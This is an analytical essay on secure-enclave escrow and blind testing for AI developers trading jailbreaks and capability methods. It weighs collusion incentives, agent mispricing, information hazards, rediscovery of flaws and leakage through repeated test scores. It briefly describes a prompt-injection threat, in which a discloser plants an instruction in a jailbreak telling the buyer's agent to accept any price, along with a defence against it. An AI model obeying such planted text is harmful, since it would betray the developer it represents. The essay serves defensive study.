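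Stephenson and colleagues accept that a host might break into its own enclave, and try to make the theft unprofitable. They split the secret among several providers, each with its own enclave. Any m providers can reconstruct the secret together, but a smaller group learns nothing, so stealing it requires m of them to collude.

Let q_m be the chance that somebody detects a conspiracy of m providers. If nobody does, the providers share the secret's value ω, and each gets ω/m. If somebody does, each pays a penalty C. Conspiring is not worthwhile as long as

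(1 − q_m) × ω/m ≤ q_m × C.

Rearranging this gives the highest value that the escrow can protect:

Φ = C × m × q_m / (1 − q_m).

The ceiling is the penalty multiplied by the number of conspirators and by the odds of being caught, q_m / (1 − q_m).

If q is the chance of catching a single provider, the model sets

q_m = 1 − (1 − q)^(m^γ).

When γ is 1, each conspirator runs its own separate risk of being caught. When γ is larger, big conspiracies attract more attention than the separate risks would imply. (The paper mislabels the chance of detection in two intermediate steps, but its final formula agrees with this one.)

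In their example, Stephenson and colleagues assume that three of five providers must collude, that q is 0.005, and that γ is 2. The chance of catching the three is then 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. They estimate the penalty by assuming that a provider caught stealing would lose all its enclave business. If that market brings in $15 billion a year at a 25% profit margin, and future profits are discounted at 10% a year, it is worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion for each of the five providers. The ceiling is then about $1 billion.

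This figure depends heavily on γ. If detection is independent, so that γ is 1, the chance of catching the three falls to about 1.5% and the ceiling to $0.34 billion. With the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives:

| Providers that must collude | Ceiling if γ = 1 | Ceiling if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 million | $38 million |
| 2 | $151 million | $304 million |
| 3 | $341 million | $1.04 billion |
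| 5 | $952 million | $5.01 billion |

Requiring all five would offer the most protection, but then a single provider that went offline could block a sale that both sides wanted.

The top row is probably the most realistic for AI developers. Splitting a secret protects it while the providers store it, but the recipient's agent has to read the whole finding and try it on a model. If one enclave puts the pieces together for this, its host can steal the finding without accomplices. Stephenson and colleagues have in mind cryptographic methods that compute on the pieces without combining them. But the Ritual engineer warns that such methods greatly reduce speed and increase network traffic, and running a large language model this way would probably be far too slow.

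A neutral host would also have less to lose from a scandal, since the hosts with the most to lose are mostly the ones that compete with the developers. If the two developers avoided the big cloud companies and chose a small data centre that would lose $50 million if it were caught, the ceiling for a single provider would be only about $250,000, with q still at 0.005.

Nobody really knows q, and for small values the ceiling is almost proportional to it. If q were 0.0005 instead of 0.005, the $1 billion ceiling would fall to about $100 million. If nobody could ever detect a break-in, the ceiling would be zero however large the penalty. Researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves without leaving obvious traces, so a low q seems more plausible than a high one, at least for a host that works alone and keeps quiet about what it learned.

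No one seems to have published an estimate of what a secret about a frontier model's abilities is worth, but two figures suggest a rough range. In its July 2026 account of two cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic put the computing cost of each at about $100,000. A firm that could repeat such a search would not usually pay much more than that for the result, unless it was in a hurry or didn't know where to look. At the high end, US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year. A method that closed a large gap between two leading models might be worth a large share of that.

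Most individual jailbreaks would therefore fall below a ceiling of $38 million, and many below $250,000. The most valuable methods for bringing out new abilities could easily exceed $38 million, and a few might exceed $1 billion. When an invention is worth more than the ceiling, Stephenson and colleagues have the seller disclose only a part worth Φ. That works for a collection of jailbreaks, but not for a single trick that is useless unless disclosed in full.

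The ceiling is also based only on what the thieves could earn. A jailbreak that criminals would buy for $1 million might help them do $500 million of damage, but the formula counts only the $1 million. It doesn't describe thieves who aren't after money either, such as an intelligence service, which wouldn't care about losing cloud customers.

### Agents that pay the wrong price

Even with perfect hardware, the recipient's agent has to decide what a finding is worth. Stephenson and colleagues examined what happens if it makes random mistakes. The agent tries to pay the seller's agreed share of the value, sω, but its offer is off by a random amount, with every error between −2s and 2s equally likely. Half of all deals fail because the offer is too low and the seller's agent rejects it. When the offer is too high, the recipient overpays, but the agent's budget caps the payment at s.

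Averaged over all inventions and all errors, the buyer's expected payoff is

(6 − 11s) / 24.

This is positive only if s is less than 6/11, about 0.545. Stephenson and colleagues call the escrow surprisingly robust because the buyer can still gain when the seller gets slightly more than half of the value and the agent makes very large errors.

However, the paper's own bargaining rule sets s at (1 + α₀) / 2, where α₀ is the fraction of the value that the seller could get without the buyer. So s is below 6/11 only if α₀ is below 1/11. If the seller could earn even a tenth of the value alone, a buyer with such an error-prone agent should expect to lose money. In the earlier example, where α₀ was 0.5 and s was 0.75, a buyer with a perfect agent would expect to gain 0.125, but a buyer with the error-prone agent would expect to lose 0.094. A rival AI developer can use its own finding far better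 than most lone inventors can, so its α₀ is likely to be well above 1/11.

In the model's defence, these errors are enormous. With s at 0.75, the agent can be wrong by 1.5 in either direction about an invention worth at most 1. If the errors lie between −E and E instead, and E is no more than s, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of

(1 − s)/4 − E/4 + E²/(12s).

In the example, the buyer now gains if E is below about 0.29. An agent that gets prices wrong by up to 0.1 still earns its owner 0.039. This is less than 0.125 mostly because the seller's agent rejects every offer below its full share, even offers better than its outside option. Many of these deals would go through if it were told to accept slightly low offers.

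Deliberate deception is a bigger problem than random error, and the model leaves it out. The discloser wants the recipient's agent to overpay and supplies the material the agent reads. If that material is a universal jailbreak, it might work on the agent too, and a dishonest discloser could add an instruction to accept any price.

The developers could guard against this by dividing the work. One copy of the recipient's model would receive the jailbreak, and a separate program would count how many of the test requests succeeded. A third program would set the price from that count, without access to the jailbreak's text. This should work well for jailbreaks, which the recipient can value by a simple test, but less well for a finding whose value depends on a careful reading, because the program that sets the price would then have to read it.

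### Agents that hold back

The discloser's agent can also fail by refusing to show the finding. Bottazzi and Park tested whether language models disclose more when they have reason to believe they are in a secure enclave. They gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent and had a buyer's agent ask about the invention. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything). They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four situations, for a total of 2,000 runs.

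| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave, with no way to check | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models more cautious, and they revealed even less than when they were told there was no enclave. A passed check hardly changed the average, but individual models reacted very differently. Seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0.569 to 0.163. GPT-4o's disclosure also fell by about 71%, and GPT-5.2 barely reacted. The models also disclosed considerably more in response to an unsupported assertion, which a dishonest host could easily make.

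Bottazzi and Park didn't use a real enclave, and the check returned a prepared answer. This makes little difference to what they measured, since a model receives only text in either case. A more serious limitation is that they scored only one reply to an opening question. A sensible negotiator might save some details for later, so a score below 1 doesn't prove that the agent misjudged its surroundings. Developers have also released more capable models since the study appeared in March 2026. However, the researchers had seen a similar problem in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, where language models that could negotiate in a supposedly sealed zone formed fewer and weaker alliances than usual.

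Two AI developers can avoid this problem fairly easily. A language model can't check its own hardware, but its owner can check the attestation before loading anything, and can then have an ordinary program hand over the whole finding. The agent would bargain over the price but would not choose what to disclose. The results matter more for an escrow in which agents decide how much to reveal, as they might if a discloser brought several findings and wanted to sell only some.

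### Checking that a finding is real

The recipient's agent also has to tell a real finding from a mistake or a fake. Two cryptographic discoveries by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, each made within about a week, show how much the difficulty of this varies.

The first was an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. The attack runs in a few hours against a deliberately weakened version of HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2026 that this makes the attack extremely easy to check, because anybody can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys.

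The second was a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher. It would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, which no computer could carry out, so people can check it only by reading the argument. Two Anthropic researchers, who weren't experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green thought it was still unclear how much of the speed-up was real.

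An escrow could work well for a finding that can be checked by running code. The discloser would load the code, and the recipient's agent would run it on an example the discloser had never seen. A finding that takes a month of expert reading to check would be much harder, because the agent would have to do that reading without asking anybody for help. Green also warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real, so an honest discloser might offer a false finding without knowing it.

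Most jailbreaks are like the HAWK attack in that the agent can try them on a copy of the recipient's model. The agent should do more than count refusals, because a model that seems to comply may still give a useless answer. It might need an expert in chemistry or hacking to judge a dangerous answer properly, but it could avoid this by using requests for which the recipient already has correct answers.

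An agent can partly check a misuse report by searching the recipient's own records for details such as the payment card linked to the fake restaurant reviews. Deciding whether the customers it finds were doing anything wrong takes judgement, and somebody may have to read their conversations.

Dangerous-capability findings vary the most in how easily the agent can check them. The agent can check the earlier finding about note-taking by running the training exercise with and without notes and comparing the scores. But if the method involves retraining the model, a proper test could take weeks of computing. If the evidence comes from laboratory work or trials with human volunteers, the agent can only read the report and decide whether to believe it.

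Mathematical findings can also be backed by a proof that a computer can check line by line, which the agent could confirm without understanding. But Green points out that such a proof is only as good as the statement it proves, and that experts often have to check whether that statement means what its author claims. The two developers could agree on the wording before the session, but only if the discloser revealed what it had proved. For a weakness in a widely used cipher, that may be the most valuable part, because the recipient would then know where to look, as with Arrow's heat-resistant metal.

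If an agent can't check a finding during the session, the escrow could release the finding but hold back part of the payment until the recipient's experts had studied it. The recipient would then have an incentive to call a good finding worthless and keep the money. An independent expert could settle the dispute, but that would bring back the human trustee the escrow was meant to replace.

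## What the recipient can do after release

Even if nobody can break into the enclave and the agents never misjudge a price, the escrow's protection ends at release. What the recipient does next may hurt both the discloser and people who had no part in the sale.

### Conditions the escrow needs

The theorem about full disclosure depends on conditions that suit an inventor and an investor. Stephenson and colleagues state some of them, and the rest follow from who appears in their model and what each party can earn:

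- *There is one buyer.* Several developers may share a weakness, and selling a finding to one of them changes what it is worth to the others. Stephenson and colleagues leave competition among buyers to future work.
- *Payment settles the matter.* Nothing the buyer does after paying affects the seller.
- *Nobody else gets hurt.* Only the buyer and the seller have anything to gain or lose.
- *The buyer keeps the information to itself.* It doesn't resell it, and its staff don't leak it.
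- *An offer reveals nothing.* If the talks fail, the buyer knows no more than it did before.
- *A sale costs the seller no more than the invention would have earned it alone.* In the model the seller gives up α₀ω, which is never more than the invention's full value. A rival could use a finding to take customers the discloser already had, which may cost more than that.

A jailbreak does the discloser little harm after the sale if the recipient will only block it, but a method for bringing out a dangerous ability can violate every condition on the list.

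### Which findings an escrow would add

A small model shows when any price could make both firms willing. It comes from no published paper, and its figures are made up. It has five quantities, all in the same units of money:

- d is what the recipient gains from having a safer model, mostly by avoiding scandals.
- g is the recipient's competitive gain, such as a better product or new customers.
- r is the discloser's competitive loss.
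- b is the discloser's benefit from a safer rival, since a disaster at one firm may bring regulation on all of them.
- h is the harm that outsiders can expect from leaks and misuse, minus the harm that sharing prevents.

If b is at least as large as r, the discloser does better by telling its rival for nothing. If b is smaller than r, the discloser needs a payment of at least r − b. The recipient will pay at most d + g. A price that suits both therefore exists whenever r − b ≤ d + g, which is the same as

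r ≤ b + d + g.

So a perfect escrow adds the cases in which r is larger than b but no larger than b + d + g. If r is larger than b + d + g, no price works.

Three findings serve as examples. The first is an ordinary jailbreak. The second is a safeguard method, such as a training method that makes a model resist a whole family of jailbreaks and also refuse innocent requests less often, which customers like. The third is a method for bringing out a dangerous but commercially useful capability.

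| Finding | d | g | r | b | Discloser needs | Recipient pays at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | Shared free |
| Safeguard method | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | Sold, but only through an escrow |
| Capability method | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 | Withheld with or without an escrow |

If the two firms split the gain equally, the safeguard method sells for 5.5 and each firm gains 2.5. The bargaining rule of Stephenson and colleagues gives this price when α₀ is 3/8. For the capability method, α₀ would have to be 9/8, but their model caps it at 1.

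With an escrow available, the jailbreak's finder might try to sell what it would otherwise have given away, and an equal split would put the price at 4.5. The recipient could refuse and wait, because the finder gains 1 by sharing the jailbreak even without payment. But the recipient may not know that, and its model stays vulnerable while they haggle. An escrow could therefore delay findings that developers now share for free. Developers could prevent this by agreeing to keep ordinary jailbreaks out of the escrow.

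### A sale that both firms want and the public should not

The price of the safeguard method doesn't depend on the harm h, because neither firm bears it. Suppose the method comes with a detailed description of the attacks it blocks, and forty of the recipient's staff read that description. If each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it over the next year, the chance of a leak is about 4%. If a leak would do 250 of damage, the expected damage is about 10. Subtracting 2 for the attacks that the better safeguard would prevent leaves an h of 8.

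The sale makes the two firms better off by a total of 5 and outsiders worse off by 8, for a net harm of 3. Without an escrow, the discloser couldn't have counted on getting the payment of 3 it needed, so Arrow's paradox would have prevented the sale and accidentally protected the public.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named these two kinds of loss in *Information Hazards*. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by obtaining information, even if nobody means any harm. An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy becomes stronger this way. In the model, r measures the competitiveness hazard and h is mostly the enemy hazard. An escrow's price can compensate a firm for a competitiveness hazard, but nobody in the negotiation represents the people exposed to an enemy hazard.

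If the law made the firms pay for the harm, they would trade only when r + h ≤ b + d + g. In this example, r + h is 12 and b + d + g is 9, so they would call off the sale. But a victim would have to trace an attack back to a leak at one company, which is rarely possible.

The firms can also fail to make a trade that would benefit the public. The discloser needs at least 9 for the capability method, but the recipient will pay at most 8. Suppose the recipient would use the method to discover that its own model was dangerous, sparing outsiders harm worth 6. A government could then make the trade happen with a subsidy of slightly more than 1, though it would have to be confident that the recipient wanted the method for testing.

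### Onward sales and leaks

Once the recipient has a copy of the safeguard method, it can resell it, which is Arrow's other obstacle. The discloser loses a net 3 for each rival that gets the method. If the recipient passes it to one more developer, the discloser loses 6, which is still less than the 8 the recipient would pay at most. If the recipient passes it to two, the discloser loses 9, and no price suits both sides. A discloser that expects this will refuse to sell unless it can sell to the other developers first.

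Passing the finding to another developer with the same weakness benefits the public and may even be the best outcome, but passing it to attackers can do enormous harm. A clause that forbids all onward sharing blocks both, so it would be better for the discloser to name the developers that are allowed to receive the finding and to price the sale accordingly.

The risk of a leak grows over time. With the same forty readers and the same one-in-a-thousand chance, the probability of a leak within five years is about 18%, assuming nobody leaves and nobody new reads the finding. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard includes information that might spread, so a finding in a rival's files is a hazard from the day it arrives. The recipient can reduce the hazard by letting fewer people read the finding and deleting it once the repair works.

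### What an offer gives away

During the Second World War, the US government kept secret both the methods of the Manhattan Project, its programme to build an atomic bomb, and the fact that some of them worked. Stephenson and colleagues argue in an appendix that merely admitting to a controlled chain reaction would have steered competing programmes away from dead ends. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard, and Arrow's heat-resistant metal is another example.

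Stephenson and colleagues raise the problem as a drawback of a different technique, in which the seller uses cryptography to prove that an invention has some property without revealing how it works. An escrow has the same drawback if the discloser has to describe the finding to interest the recipient. For example, telling the recipient "We have a method that gets models like yours to pass the hardest network-defence exercise" would already reveal most of the finding.

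Suppose the offer alone gives the recipient half the value of the safeguard method. The recipient gains 4 without paying, and the discloser loses 1.5, half of the net 3 it would lose from full disclosure. The remaining half is worth 4 to the recipient, and the discloser would lose another 1.5 by sharing it, so an equal split of the gains puts the price at 2.75. The discloser ends up 0.25 worse off than if it had kept quiet. In this example, the discloser shouldn't make an offer that gives away more than 5/11 of the value, or about 45%. The enclave protects everything that goes into it, but the offer is made outside it, so Arrow's paradox recurs at the offer stage.

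The escrow does have one advantage over cryptographic proofs, because the recipient doesn't need to know which questions to ask. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that a thing can lift 10,000 pounds, pays for what they assume is a forklift, and receives an elephant. In an escrow the recipient's agent sees the whole finding, so the invitation can be vague, and "We have something that affects your model" might be enough.

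Even a vague invitation draws attention. Bostrom describes an attention hazard, in which someone points an adversary towards the most promising part of a large search. He notes that clumsy attempts to hide something can have the same effect. If a developer that normally sends its jailbreaks by email suddenly asks for an enclave, its rival will guess that this finding is different and may start looking for it.

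Two developers could avoid this by holding a session every month, whether or not either had anything to sell. A developer with nothing to offer would load a blank file. After a failed session, each side would learn only that there had been no deal, which could mean a blank file, a finding the recipient already had, or a disagreement over the price. The sessions would take little work if they were automatic. The monthly schedule would help less after a sale, because the recipient would then have the finding.

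### Repairs that reveal the flaw

Even a recipient that only wants to fix its model may spread the finding by doing so. Software companies have long faced this problem with security updates. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can work out what was wrong, then attack people who haven't installed the update.

AI has made that comparison much faster. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026), a survey led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write attacks on browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only what was public when each came out. Attackers can also look for fixes that a project has made in its working code but not yet in the version people use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers,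 2026), an interview with a researcher who studies these gaps, says in its introduction that finding them used to be very hard and is now very easy.

Real attacks haven't clearly sped up to match. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency listed as exploited within 90 days of their entry in the public catalogue. The median delay between entry and listing was 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. The security firm Mandiant instead measures the average time from a patch to the first observed attack. That fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning attacks came a week before the patch on average. Most of the fall happened before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether defenders have coped well with the new tools or attackers haven't yet used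 them on a large scale.

A chatbot's developer usually runs the model on its own servers, so a patch reaches every user at once and outsiders can't read the changed code. But an attacker can send the same thousand requests before and after an update and see which ones the model has started to refuse. If the new refusals share an odd phrasing, the attacker has learned roughly what the jailbreak was and can try it on other companies' models. Downloadable models are more exposed because the old version stays in circulation and anyone can compare it with the new one.

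Selling a jailbreak to one developer may endanger another developer's customers. If A tells B and B repairs its model, attackers may learn enough from the repair to attack C, which A never told. It is safest for A to tell every affected developer at once and for them all to release their repairs on the same day. An escrow built for one buyer doesn't arrange this, though several recipients could join a session.

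A recipient can also do nothing. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws to outside software projects, and found that the projects had fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported in carefully selected batches but only 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. The programmes differ in many other ways, including how serious the flaws were, so the selection may not explain the whole gap. Still, charging a price might also make recipients more likely to act on a finding. A developer that has paid 5.5 for one probably means to use it, whereas a developer that receives three hundred free jailbreaks in a single file may not open it for weeks.

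### Whether somebody else will find it anyway

Secrecy is less useful if others are likely to make the same discovery. There seem to be no published figures on how often separate teams find the same jailbreak, but security researchers have studied this for software flaws.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data on more than 200 previously unknown flaws for which a private group had built working attacks between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.8% of the group's stock in a typical year, 0.9% over 90 days, and 40% over the full 14 years. The attacks remained usable for an average of 6.9 years, which suggests that a secret can keep its value for years.

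*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. At least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of the more than 2,600 flaws in its records, with rates of 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically.

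The two studies don't really conflict, because they looked at different groups. Ablon and Bogart compared one group's private stock of flaws with those that became public, and they suggest that people who look for flaws to exploit use different methods from people who look for flaws to report. Herr and colleagues counted how often people reporting to the same companies, many of them hoping for a reward, found the same flaws. Rival AI developers are more like the second group, since their testers try similar things on similar models.

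Both studies predate AI systems that look for flaws. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, said that reports had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said that duplicate reports from different people, which had never happened before, now arrived daily. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, complained of "enormous duplication" because different people were using the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes new kernel documentation, according to which several researchers often find the same AI-detected flaw on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* reports that people must now submit AI-found flaws in the kernel publicly.

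Other projects have drawn similar conclusions. Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed flaws to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that somebody else would probably have found them if the project hadn't asked for the scan. He had already announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) that curl would handle all but the more serious flaws in public, mainly because the volume of reports was exhausting the maintainers. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) went further, arguing that confidentiality matters much less when attackers can use their own model to find the same flaws.

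However, a test by the security vendor Echo found little overlap between the flaws that different models detected. Echo had three leading models search the same three open-source projects. After it removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that only one was found by all three models. Another 20 were found by two models, and the remaining 100 by only one.

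Duplicates arrive every day even though the models rarely agree, perhaps partly because one search finds only some of the flaws a model is able to find. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 flaws that AI had already discovered once. The best model rediscovered 65 of them in four attempts, and the ten together found 85. But on average a single attempt found only about two-thirds of what the same model found in four. Two searches can therefore miss each other's results by chance, while thousands of people running the same tools every week will constantly find the same flaws.

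Simecek and colleagues made the task easier by telling the models which files to look in. The flaws that every model missed were mostly in C, the language of much basic internet software. In a smaller test that also gave the models the file, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Those models are no longer the strongest. The evidence suggests that there is now little point in keeping easy findings secret, and that hard ones may stay secret longer, but probably not for the 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart measured. Even very hard flaws can be found twice, as happened with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found independently.

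Rediscovery affects the firms and the public differently. Suppose the recipient has an even chance of finding the capability method by itself within weeks. Being told now is then worth about half as much to the recipient, and the discloser loses about half as much by telling it. The lowest price the discloser will accept falls from 9 to 4.5, and the most the recipient will pay falls from 8 to 4, so there is still no deal. With less at stake, a little goodwill is more likely to change the decision, but a discloser that had good commercial reasons to keep quiet still has them.

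A sale that would otherwise harm the public can benefit it if attackers might discover the same techniques anyway. In the harmful sale of the safeguard method, a leak was likely to do 10 of damage. If attackers have an even chance of discovering the techniques without the leak, it adds only 5. That lowers h from 8 to 3 and turns the sale's net harm of 3 into a net good of 2. The case for sharing is stronger still if attackers are already using a technique, because little is left to leak and the repair is urgent.

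### Holding the recipient to its word

The recipient can sign a contract limiting how it uses the capability method. This could deter misuse and also make possible some trades that would otherwise fail at any price. If the contract allows the method to be used only for safety tests, the recipient's competitive gain, g, falls from 6 to 0, and the discloser's loss, r, might fall from 10 to 2. The discloser then needs at least 1 and the recipient will pay up to 2, so they can agree on 1.5.

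But the discloser has to believe the promise. After release, the recipient could earn 6 by breaking it. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty must be at least 60 to deter the recipient. That is 30 times what the method is worth to it for safety, and few firms would sign such a contract for so small a benefit.

An audit could reduce the penalty needed to a reasonable level. If independent inspectors could read the recipient's training records and had an even chance of noticing misuse, a penalty of 12 would be enough. The recipient could deposit that sum in advance, so that the discloser needn't sue to collect it. Inspectors could fairly easily check whether the recipient had trained a model on a particular set of examples, but they would find it much harder to check whether an engineer who had read the method used the general idea six months later in a different project.

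Rediscovery makes this enforcement harder because it makes a cheat's claim of independent discovery more believable, and an honest recipient that found the method itself may look guilty. Stephenson and colleagues say one advantage of the escrow is that nobody gets punished by mistake, but that holds only until release. A recipient could protect itself by depositing dated, encrypted records of its own research before each session. In a dispute, it could open the relevant record to prove that it had already been working on the idea.

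Another option is to wait before releasing the most sensitive findings, because leads in AI don't last long. Lbath and colleagues found that on twelve security benchmarks, models that anyone can download tend to match closed ones about eight months later. GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, and it built complete attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If the capability method loses half its competitive value in the first few months, g falls to 3 and r to 5. The discloser then needs 4 and the recipient will pay up to 5, so a sale that was impossible at first may go through a few months later.

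The same figures show that a delay gives the public limited protection. Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting access to the strongest models slows the spread of their hacking abilities only by months, and that defenders should assume attackers have those abilities. If the recipient's own tests have missed a dangerous ability in its model, its staff will remain unaware of it during the delay. A fixed delay therefore suits methods whose main value is commercial, but not warnings about dangerous abilities.

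The discloser can also release a finding in stages, first to three or four named people on the recipient's safety team and then to others only if they need it. With four readers instead of forty, and the same chance that each will leak, the probability of a leak within a year falls from about 4% to about 0.4%. The expected damage in the earlier example falls from 10 to 1, which is less than the damage prevented by sharing the finding. Staged release burdens the recipient very little and also reduces commercial misuse, since the people who build the product never see the method.

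Finally, developers can stop dealing with a recipient that misuses a finding. Stephenson and colleagues' model covers a single sale, so they leave reputation and repeated dealings to later research. In the safeguard example, the recipient gained 2.5 from the sale. Suppose misuse would bring it a one-time gain of 6. If it has an even chance of being caught, the threat of losing future purchases deters it only if it expects to make at least five more like this one. With a one-in-ten chance, it would need to expect 24. Exclusion should therefore work fairly well among a few firms that trade often and watch each other closely, and badly against a firm that is about to leave the market or pull far ahead.

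If a developer were excluded from all sharing and its model had a serious weakness, its customers and the victims of any attack would suffer for something its managers did. Other developers could instead refuse to sell it any more methods for bringing out capabilities, but still send it every jailbreak that works on its model.

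## Using a finding without handing it over

Contracts, audits and staged release are all meant to restrain a recipient that already has the finding. Withholding it would be safer. To make its model safer, a developer often needs only the answer to a question, such as whether the model would help with an attack if prompted in the right way. The developer can get that answer without learning the method.

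### Blind testing

In a blind test, the discloser loads a secret test into an enclave and the recipient loads its model. The enclave runs the test, releases a score or a list of the categories the model failed, and deletes everything else. Unlike an escrow, a blind test never releases the finding, even if both sides are happy with the result.

Both sides of an escrow can read its program before they load anything. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that a blind test is harder to check, because the developer's code for running its model may be a trade secret, and so may the tester's code for grading the answers. Their solution is to let each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

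The first trial involved no real secrets. In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to run GPT-2, a small public model, on five entries from a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues reported in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the computation took 71 seconds of the 28-minute process, and that people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

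Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot of 2026 protected real secrets on both sides. The firm supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in Google's cloud on one Nvidia H100 chip, in an enclave protected by Intel TDX. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Google couldn't see the model's responses in either test, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff graded the responses, so more than a score left the enclave. The technical report doesn't give the scores or the price. It puts the slowdown from the enclave at less than 5% and names legal agreements and code review as the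 main bottleneck.

The testers still had to trust Google a good deal. Google couldn't easily rebuild its code from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Google's service also signed and checked the attestation on Google's machines. A non-profit may be comfortable with that, but two rivals would need a neutral host, and the model's owner would have to open more of its code to inspection. The pilot also didn't attempt to use many chips at once, which the largest models require.

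Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, gave detailed costs for a similar design. Their enclave also signs a public statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the test and the model, so customers can later check that they are using the model that earned the score. For their prototype, they put 500 prompts from each of three standard tests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. They used one of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, where the model had to run on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

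| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| AI chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave run therefore cost about 48 times as much as the run on the AI chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the AI chip with an ordinary processor outside the enclave.) At these rates, a test of 500 prompts using 500 tokens each would cost only about $15 but take 38 hours, so time is a bigger obstacle than money. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with AI chips to cut the extra cost to as little as five times, and the 2026 pilot used such a chip.

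They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. A blind test for a dangerous ability should use the full model, since a compressed copy might fail where the full model would succeed.

The recipient can't see the test, so it can't be sure the test is fair. A rival that wanted to delay the recipient's launch could load a test that every model fails. To guard against this, the enclave could also run the test on two control models, one that refuses almost everything and one with no safeguards, without identifying the models to the discloser's program. A fair test should pass the first and fail the second.

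### What a score gives away

A recipient that can repeat a blind test may be able to work out its contents. Suppose the recipient guesses that a secret jailbreak is one of 1,024 known ways to disguise a request. It makes a copy of its model that blocks 512 of them and runs the test. If the copy passes, the jailbreak is among those 512; otherwise it is among the rest. Each run halves the list, so ten runs leave a single technique. If the discloser allows only three runs, 128 remain.

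A numerical score makes the search faster. The recipient could sort the techniques into four groups and have its model never refuse the first group, refuse the second a third of the time, refuse the third two-thirds of the time, and always refuse the fourth. The refusal rate over 50 test requests would almost always show which group the jailbreak was in, and five runs would be enough. In general, r runs with b distinguishable results each can distinguish up to bʳ possibilities.

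A list of failed categories reveals even more. Twelve categories allow 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists, so the recipient could block each technique in a different combination of categories and identify the jailbreak from a single run. But these searches can find only a technique that the recipient has already thought of and knows how to block. If the jailbreak is new, the model fails even with all 1,024 techniques blocked.

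*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes a real search of this kind. Contestants in a data-science competition had to sort 512 medical images into three categories, and could submit their guesses for scoring up to five times a day. Whitehill worked out the answers from the scores, without building a system to sort the images. He chose his guesses for a few images at a time so that every combination of correct answers would produce a different score, then worked backwards from the score to the answers. After 98 rounds he had all 512 answers and was ranked fourth out of 848.

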